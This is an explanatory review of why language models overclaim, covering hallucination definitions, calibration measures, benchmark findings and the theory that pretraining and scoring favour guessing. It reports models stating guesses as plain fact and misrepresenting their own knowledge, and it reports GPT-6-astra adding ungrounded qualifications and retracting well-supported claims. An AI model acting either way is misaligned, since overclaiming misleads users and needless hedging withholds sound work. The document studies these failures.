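# Why language models assert more than their evidence supports, and how explicit instructions change this

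## What it means for an answer to claim more than its evidence supports

An overclaim is a statement made with more certainty, precision or scope than the speaker's evidence supports. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They tend to sound equally fluent and assured whether they have a lot of evidence or almost none. People overclaim too, but a chatbot's manner gives fewer clues that it is doing so.

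On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the letters most commonly stand for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's chatbot began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, though the researchers do not give the correct expansion.

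Claude's answer has no word beginning with B, so the acronym itself was evidence against it. GPT-5's answer opens more cautiously, conceding that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it then includes its invented meaning among "the most common meanings", which adds an unsupported claim about usage. A reliable human assistant who had never seen the acronym would have said so or asked where it came from.

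### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. It provides only examples of fluent language, from which the model learns spelling, grammar and facts that many documents repeat. The model also learns what acronym expansions generally look like, which is enough for it to produce one for an acronym that rarely appeared in the text.

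Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model good replies to imitate, collect ratings of its answers from people or other programs, and adjust it so highly rated answers become more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages leave a model likely to guess, because pretraining cannot supply rare facts and the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

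A developer can steer a deployed model without further training by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A hospital might use one to require that every answer come from its own guidelines. The model may then receive instructions from several parties at once, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the company through developers to users.

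### Overclaiming, hallucination, lying and plain error

Much of the work on overclaiming concerns scientific writing. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for scoring exaggeration in research papers, defines overclaiming as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence allows, whether or not the claim is true. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) counts a claim as overstated if the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it. Examples include writing "consistently" about results that vary and generalising beyond the cases tried.

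Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, draws on two philosophers of language to explain why claiming more than the evidence supports is a fault in its own right, even though the claim might be true. Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow unspoken maxims, and Bakhshi takes two of these to require that the strength of an assertion match the speaker's evidence. Robert Brandom treated an assertion as a commitment, which the speaker needs some entitlement to make. Bakhshi compares the sentence "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory" with the claim, introduced by "Without question", that sleep deprivation destroys retention in every domain of cognition. A reader who accepts the stronger claim will reason as if the effect were large and the science settled. The reader's later conclusions will then also go beyond the evidence,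 and the original speaker never has to answer for them.

From here on, "hallucination", the more familiar word, means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers define it differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others apply it to any departure from a supplied document, or even to answers that openly express doubt. Kim and colleagues would reserve the term for confident wrong answers, where "confident" means only that the response expresses no uncertainty, so they would not count "I am not sure, but maybe Paris" as a hallucination even when the answer is Rome. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three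 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so.

A hallucination is a false statement, while an overclaim is a statement that says more than its evidence supports. A statement can be one without being the other, but the two are easy to confuse here because the PGGB answers are both.

An answer can be correct and still claim more than its evidence supports. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no idea when someone's birthday is and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the guess happens to be right, a fact-checker would find no error, but the model had just as much reason to give any of the other 364 dates, so the answer is still an overclaim. If correct guesses were excused, whether a model had overclaimed would depend on luck.

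Invented precision is harder to spot. Suppose a document states that a bridge opened in the 1930s, and the model answers that it opened on 14 May 1934. The decade is correct and supported, so a grader checking only for that would pass the answer, but nothing in the document supports the exact date. If the date is wrong, the answer also contains a hallucination, and even if it is right, it is still a lucky guess.

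In the opposite case, the claim is false but the evidence was good. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models cite medical guidelines, points out that a claim can have the full support of its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. If the model had no sign of this, it made an error but did not overclaim. By the letter of the definition above, it also hallucinated, which is one reason not to use "hallucinate" and "overclaim" interchangeably. If the model did have a sign, such as a publication date several years old, its evidence supported "the 2019 guideline recommends" but not "doctors now recommend".

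An answer counts as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, under the definition that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adopts from earlier work. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise studies false answers that models give under an incentive, on questions they can answer correctly. Nothing suggests that the three chatbots had the correct expansion of PGGB and withheld it. But a model might lack the answer, carry some internal signal that it lacks it, and still answer without qualification. It would then be misrepresenting its own state of knowledge, though not lying about PGGB. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where an answer departs from the model's internal "beliefs", from mere non-truthfulness, where the answer is wrong whatever those beliefs are.

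Anthropic distinguishes truthfulness from calibration in the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude. Truthfulness means sincerely asserting only what one believes, and calibration means conveying neither more nor less confidence than one has. Both norms apply to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a one-sided persuasive essay, strong wording in it is not an overclaim, because both parties understand that the essay does not report the model's views.

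### What a model has to go on

To judge whether a model has overclaimed, we need some idea of what evidence it had. That evidence may include patterns learned in training, text in the prompt, such as a contract the user has pasted in, and results from tools such as a web search or a calculator. It may also include the model's own reasoning, which is only as good as its premises. A model can build a coherent argument on an early mistake. Each kind of evidence can fall short in a different way, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests several gaps separately, including facts the model lacks, outdated knowledge, and a value missing from a supplied document.

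Evidence from training is the hardest to inspect, because nobody can look up what a model has retained. Kim and colleagues propose a behavioural test. They take a question the model got wrong and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it, which they call a semantic illusion. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, but repeated failure can't prove that the knowledge is absent, because another paraphrase might still reveal it. The measured rate of confabulation is therefore an upper limit on how often the model had no accessible knowledge to draw on.

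When the source text is in the prompt, whether a claim appears supported depends on how much of that text it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to each clinical claim. Some claims turned an association into a cause, applied a recommendation to a wider population, or strengthened it to a "must". By far the most common problem was added detail. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation gave the dose and the benefit without the week. The model's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers searched everything the model had read for the missing support, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the apparent overclaiming was therefore a failure to show evidence that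 the model had. A clinician who saw only the quotations could not have distinguished these claims from unsupported ones.

A model can stay within its evidence in several ways. It can abstain (decline to answer) by replying "I don't know" or asking for missing information ("where did you see PGGB?"). It can hedge (mark a claim as uncertain) with words such as "I think" or "might". It can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, for example by dating the bridge to the 1930s rather than to a particular year. Or it can name the source and let the reader judge how far to trust it.

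Hedging is the easiest of these to do and to fake. Bakhshi distinguishes markers that tie a claim to some evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds like doubt but expresses none, and found performed hesitancy to be twice as dense in essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models as in human essays. The prompt may explain some of the difference, since it told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human essayists had no such instruction. Caution can also go too far. Anthropic uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, and counts them as a breach of honesty.

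### Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The confidence may be verbal, which the model reports in words or numbers when asked, or internal, which researchers read from the model's output probabilities or activations. If a calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 70%, about seven should come true. Even with perfect calibration and independent forecasts, exactly seven would come true only about 27% of the time, so ten forecasts are far too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

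The idea has looser and stricter versions, which Kalai and colleagues explain with an analogy to rain forecasts, inspired by the statistician Philip Dawid. The looser version requires only that the average forecast match the share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter version requires a match at every forecast level, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

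A small invented example illustrates the other common measures. A model is given eight questions, abstains on two, and answers the other six, stating its confidence in each answer.

| Question | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 80% | right |
| 3 | 80% | wrong |
| 4 | 70% | right |
| 5 | 60% | right |
| 6 | 40% | wrong |
| 7 | none | abstained |
| 8 | none | abstained |

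Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, here 6/8, or 75%. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answered, here 2/6, or about 33%. Both figures are necessary because a model can lower its risk by answering very few questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, which gives a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, which gives a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of 76%.

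The Brier score looks at the confidence figures themselves. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, take the gap between confidence and result, square it, and average over the answers:

Brier = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 6 ≈ 0.18

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The confident mistake on question 3 contributes more than half the total.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in five pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5/8, or about 0.69.

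A second model gives the same six answers but reports a confidence of two-thirds for every one. Since two-thirds of the answers are right, its calibration is perfect. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.22, and its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help the user find the two wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

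To withhold its wrong answer to question 3, the first model would have to withhold every answer at 80% confidence or below, including three of its four correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulated the same tradeoff at larger scale, using a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the valid answers.

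A model can also rank hypotheses well but assign them poorly calibrated probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how probable various hypotheses were given the evidence. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, yet neither had a significantly better Brier score than a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Before any adjustment, models' stated probabilities were skewed away from the 50% base rate and took only a handful of distinct values. Rescaling can correct such probabilities without changing the ranking. Because the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a better score does not by itself show better calibration.

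A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a confidence signal has much to do with the answer. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), an estimator that used only each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect calibration, even though it could not distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question.

Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. It has no calibration error and a perfect Brier score, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to rank. Of the measures above, only the selective risk, at 100%, reveals that its answers are wrong. If the 0% appears beside each answer, the model may not be overclaiming, though Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings and would be better off without the answers. But researchers can also collect confidence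 separately, after the answer, where users don't see it. In that case "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy" still reaches the reader as an unqualified statement of fact, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

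## How often first answers overclaim

People who ask a chatbot an ordinary question rarely ask how sure it is, so the wording of the answer is their only clue to how much evidence supports it. Many experiments depart from this everyday use by asking the model for a confidence figure or warning it that a wrong answer is worse than none. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to everyday use by asking five models factual questions without mentioning certainty. They then checked whether the models asked for missing information and how they worded their answers.

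### Questions with a piece missing

Before scoring any answers, Sadi and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They took 142 factual questions from existing tests and wrote a second version of each that left out the main thing it referred to. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same, so each question served as its own comparison. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The models' only standing instruction was to answer accurately and concisely.

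Most people would respond to the shortened question by asking, "Which chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with little variation between models (31.7% to 35.9%), and answered the rest.

| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
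| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Right answers became much rarer while wrong answers did not become more common overall, so selective risk, the error rate among the answers the models chose to give, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Since the models might have asked for clarification mainly on the harder questions, or mainly on the easier ones, Sadi and colleagues also looked at the 469 cases in which the same model answered both versions of the same question. The model got only the complete version right in 97 of them and only the incomplete version right in 20, a net loss of about 16 percentage points, which is slightly more than the drop in the overall figures.

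Even this understates the overclaiming, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer. A model that replies "Apache" matches the answer key, but it had to decide which chief the user meant. Some of the shortened questions still contained enough clues for a fair inference, but where they didn't, a careful speaker would have begun with a condition such as "if you mean Geronimo". Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing.

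Two raters sorted the answers by wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely"), and qualified, which covered everything in between, including plain statements. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not rated as hedged and only 2.1% were assertive, so the typical error was a plain statement of fact. Some of the errors counted as unhedged did contain a mild warning, because the qualified level also included words such as "likely" and "generally".

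Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the hedges were somewhat informative. But 40.2% of unhedged answers were still wrong, and the AUROC, the chance that ranking answers by their wording puts a right one above a wrong one, was only 0.56. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

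The 33.7% figure depends on a correction to the ratings. Both raters had at first marked replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, and because they agreed closely, the usual check on raters didn't reveal the problem. A later review, partly with AI help, relabelled 238 replies to incomplete questions as abstentions. These account for the entire 33.7%, except for one reply that ran out of space before producing any text. Without the correction, the models would have appeared never to ask for clarification, and their error rate on incomplete questions would have been roughly two thirds. The correction follows the registered scoring rules, and the published data list every changed label.

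These percentages may not apply to the leading commercial models. Sadi and colleagues tested none of them, and they ran the five models they did test with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The request for concise answers may also have led the models to omit some caveats.

### Medical questions with a warning attached

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making medical questions uncertain. They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with every answer. Four of the models date from 2024, so the results for GPT-5, the newest, deserve the most attention.

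In the first experiment they left the questions intact and varied a note beside them:

- The baseline had no note.
- The mildest note mentioned that some clinical details might be incomplete.
- A stronger one warned of ambiguous or partly missing information and asked the model to consider this before answering.
- The strongest warned that the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis, and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain.

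GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 83.6% with and without the warnings. Its average confidence stayed between 79.8% and 80.9%, slightly below its accuracy at every level. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure to take in the warnings. That seems too harsh, because nothing was actually missing from the questions, and GPT-5 would have been less well calibrated if it had become much less confident.

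The second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option on 19.2% of questions and a wrong answer on the other 80.8%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained on 38.2%, so the newer model did worse by this measure, although GPT-5's average confidence was lower (69%, against 86% for GPT-4o).

The 80.8% is hard to interpret, however. The question still contained all its details, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true, and a model that knew the right answer but could not find it among the options might reasonably have picked the closest one. The confidence figures are stronger evidence of overclaiming. GPT-5's confidence averaged 69% on a set of questions where it made the acceptable choice less than a fifth of the time, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of all the questions.

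### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The most current figures for leading commercial models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are meant for experts, and models must answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

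AA-Omniscience differs from Sadi and colleagues' test in its prompt. Models must give just the answer, with no explanation, which leaves little room for a hedge. The prompt also includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. AA-Omniscience therefore measures whether models admit ignorance when encouraged to. Presumably they would guess at least as often without the encouragement.

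Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

A rate of 57% means that, when the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. This is different from the share of all its answers that are false. Other sources divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, or by the questions answered, which can produce very different rates.

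The table below applies all three methods to three cases. The first is the earlier invented example of eight questions, with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. The second uses OpenAI's figures for GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. The third is Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong.

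| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented example | GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 25% | 26% | about 12% |
| questions answered (selective risk) | 33% | 54% | about 13% |
| questions not answered correctly | 50% | 33% | about 57% |

The two real models were given different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows how the choice of denominator could reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 has a much lower selective risk than the other model but a much higher "hallucination rate", because it fails on relatively few questions but usually gives a wrong answer when it does.

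The reversal can nearly happen within a single test. In the first AA-Omniscience results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting. GPT-5 also got far more questions right (39% against 16%). Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply that about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it gave far fewer answers.

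More knowledge does not by itself make a model more likely to admit ignorance. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models recalled more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). That rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24%, and the two models' net scores were level.

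A low rate can also be misleading, because a model could reach 0% by never answering. Its net score would be 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first results, because only three scored above zero. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is much higher, and the gain is more impressive because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

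Not every strong model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On the current test, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, each have a hallucination rate of 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest rate at 8%, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows a lot. But it does show that some current models will withhold an answer when told that they may.

### Hedging what the evidence supports

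Some models now also make the opposite mistake. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tested this on 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph to hold up under peer review, seeing only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from. Another language model then counted "ungrounded qualifications", meaning doubts and restrictions with no basis in the material the rewriting model had been given.

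In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors used 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.08, GPT-5.5 used 0.47 and GPT-6-astra used 1.30. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, writing that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. No other model retracted more than 1%. Strong over-hedging of this kind is therefore specific to the recent GPT models rather than general to new models.

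How often models add qualifications also depends heavily on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model qualified claims more than the originals did. Models added qualifications when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph or mentioned peer review, and did so most often when it asked them to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Threatening them with harsh reviewers had more effect than asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance. In another experiment, the models reviewed their own paragraphs and then revised them. After one round, the three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%.

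In a test closer to an ordinary first answer, the researchers gave the models a sheet listing a paper's methods and results and asked them to write the paragraphs themselves. The prompt did not mention review, but GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph, at a rate of 0.98 per 100 words. None of the other eleven models exceeded 0.22.

A qualification with no basis in one paragraph might make sense given the whole paper, so two PhD students read the full papers and judged a sample of the changes from the condition that named reviewers' concerns. They agreed that GPT-6-astra had changed 20 claims that were overstated or that the paper contradicted, and they judged all 20 changes warranted. They also agreed that all four of its changes to well-supported claims were unnecessary. In one of these, GPT-6-astra wrote that authorship and length "alone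 do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more.

The added qualifications fared worse than the retractions. The students checked 60 of them and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A careful reader would learn nothing new from the redundant ones, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

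GPT-6-astra could identify many overstated claims, but it left nearly all of them unchanged when asked only to polish the text. A researcher who asks only for smoother prose will usually get a draft that reads better but still contains the original overclaims.

AI reviewers may also reward heavier hedging more than it deserves. When another model deleted only the qualifications from the rewrites, the reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, although part of the drop may reflect lost content. Four PhD students, however, found GPT-6-astra's heavily qualified versions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain. Four readers are too few to settle the matter, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers to judge how cautious a text should be.

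### Which questions bring out overclaiming

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on complete questions about widely known facts, getting 18.4% wrong on those from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set. Across complete and incomplete questions, the error rate was 57.4% for specialist subjects and 34.0% for general ones, with a gap of at least 21 points in every model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are deliberately misleading. Still, the lack of hedging was similar whether the question was incomplete or the model lacked the knowledge to answer it.

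In the same study, fourteen questions contained phrases such as "Which of the following" but had accidentally lost their lists of options, so even the "complete" versions made no sense. The five models answered these versions 61 times out of 70, and 56 of those answers were wrong. They asked for help less often than when the researchers had removed something on purpose. Perhaps the gap is easier to notice in a question that mentions "this chief" than in one about symptoms or rivers, which can pass for a general question even without its list.

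The gap between what an answer claims and what the evidence supports is even harder to notice when facts change over time or differ from place to place. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports on a test in which staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and published findings on 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

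Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. When the rules differed between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. Such answers overclaim in scope, because one may be true in England while a user in Scotland has no way of telling that it doesn't apply there.

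Which?, the British consumer organisation, found the same problems in answers to money questions. ChatGPT sent users with lost pensions to an advisory service that no longer exists, and Copilot quoted capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024. Answer quality also depended on whether the user mentioned being in the UK. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes Open Data Institute research in which a model wrongly ruled out an applicant who received other benefits for the child.

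Models are also prone to error when identifying pictures and video of recent events, because they may have very little information about them. Full Fact found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

Political sensitivity, by contrast, did not seem to trigger much overclaiming. None of the chatbots in Full Fact's benchmark repeated the central piece of misinformation behind its more sensitive civic questions. Well-known falsehoods are often corrected publicly, which may give a model plenty of evidence to draw on. A question about who qualifies for a benefit can be harder, because the user may not have said where they live and nothing in the wording prompts the model to ask.

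## Why pretraining and benchmark scoring favour a guess

The best-known explanation for this guessing comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that a model trained to predict text will produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. Later training could remove them, but most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) mark answers simply as right or wrong, so a model can earn points by guessing but not by answering "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

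The claims about text prediction and scoring are theorems, and the claim about benchmarks is a count that anyone can check. Kalai and colleagues support their causal claim, that developers build models to suit the scores, more with argument than with measurement.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites passages from an accurate library. A well-trained model differs from both because it imitates the whole range of its training text, so a proof that pretraining leads to errors has to rely on that property.

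Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text's source, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. Let E be the number of plausible falsehoods. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem links the model's misclassification rate on this test to the share of falsehoods it would write:

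error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the 1/E threshold and the total its training text gives them.

The proof deals with two kinds of misjudgement. The model writes any falsehood above the line with a probability of more than 1/E, but that falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing as in judging. When true statements fall below the line, the training text still gives them some probability, and a model that imitates the text well gives about the same total to all the statements below the line, true and false. At most V of these are true, and each gets no more than 1/E, so the true ones can't account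 for much of that total and the rest must go to falsehoods.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model put too much or too little probability above the line, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training should make such an easy improvement. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, which is measured against the training text rather than the share of right answers.

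The bound can be very tight. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model that must name a date gives each of the 365 possibilities a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and misclassifies half the test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

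Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, and a model that has learned them can easily distinguish valid spellings from invalid ones. Errors can also arise when a pattern exists but the model is poorly designed to capture it. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". On an even mix of "She" and "He" sentences, it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

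Today's models have similar trouble counting letters because they receive words in chunks. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, while the later DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

To apply the theorem to birthdays, we need to know how many of them the training text lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%.

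The same reasoning works for facts. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model will get nearly all of those wrong if it answers them, so Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to err on at least about 20% of birthdays. They call the share of facts seen once the singleton rate.

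The theorem uses the once-seen birthdays to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. It doesn't assume that models get the once-seen birthdays wrong, and a model may memorise every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once. Real models also forget, which would add errors that the theorem doesn't count.

The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, relies on a neat observation. Nothing about the trained model depends on the birthday of someone it never met, so one can imagine drawing that birthday at random after training has finished. However the model judges the possible dates, its verdicts will on average be no better than a coin toss. For birthdays, the full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

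error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the 2 appears because "I don't know" counts as a valid response alongside the right date. The term containing N matters more than the 20% rule of thumb suggests. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
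|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

So the rule needs a very large body of text, and with one it is nearly exact for an ideal learner. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises everything it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest, and its error rate is barely above the singleton rate. Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula does not imply any errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

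Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a model that imitates the text will abstain on each question about as often as the text does. Imitation does not train it to abstain more on the questions it can't answer.

### How well the rare-fact account holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in *PNAS* in 2026, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope one might expect from the birthday rule. However, the models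 also became less calibrated to the text as rare facts increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

Miao and Kearns then trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, small models from 2019, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated more when facts were rarer. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns claim only its direction.

The δ term allows a more demanding test. If matching the training text forces a model to err, then deliberately worsening the match might reduce errors. Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy in completing factual prompts changed little. They suggest that repetition concentrated the model's probability on facts it had learned well, so it produced uncertain ones less often. In the GPT-2 models, though,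 late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. The theorem sets a lower bound on the error rate and does not explain this reversal.

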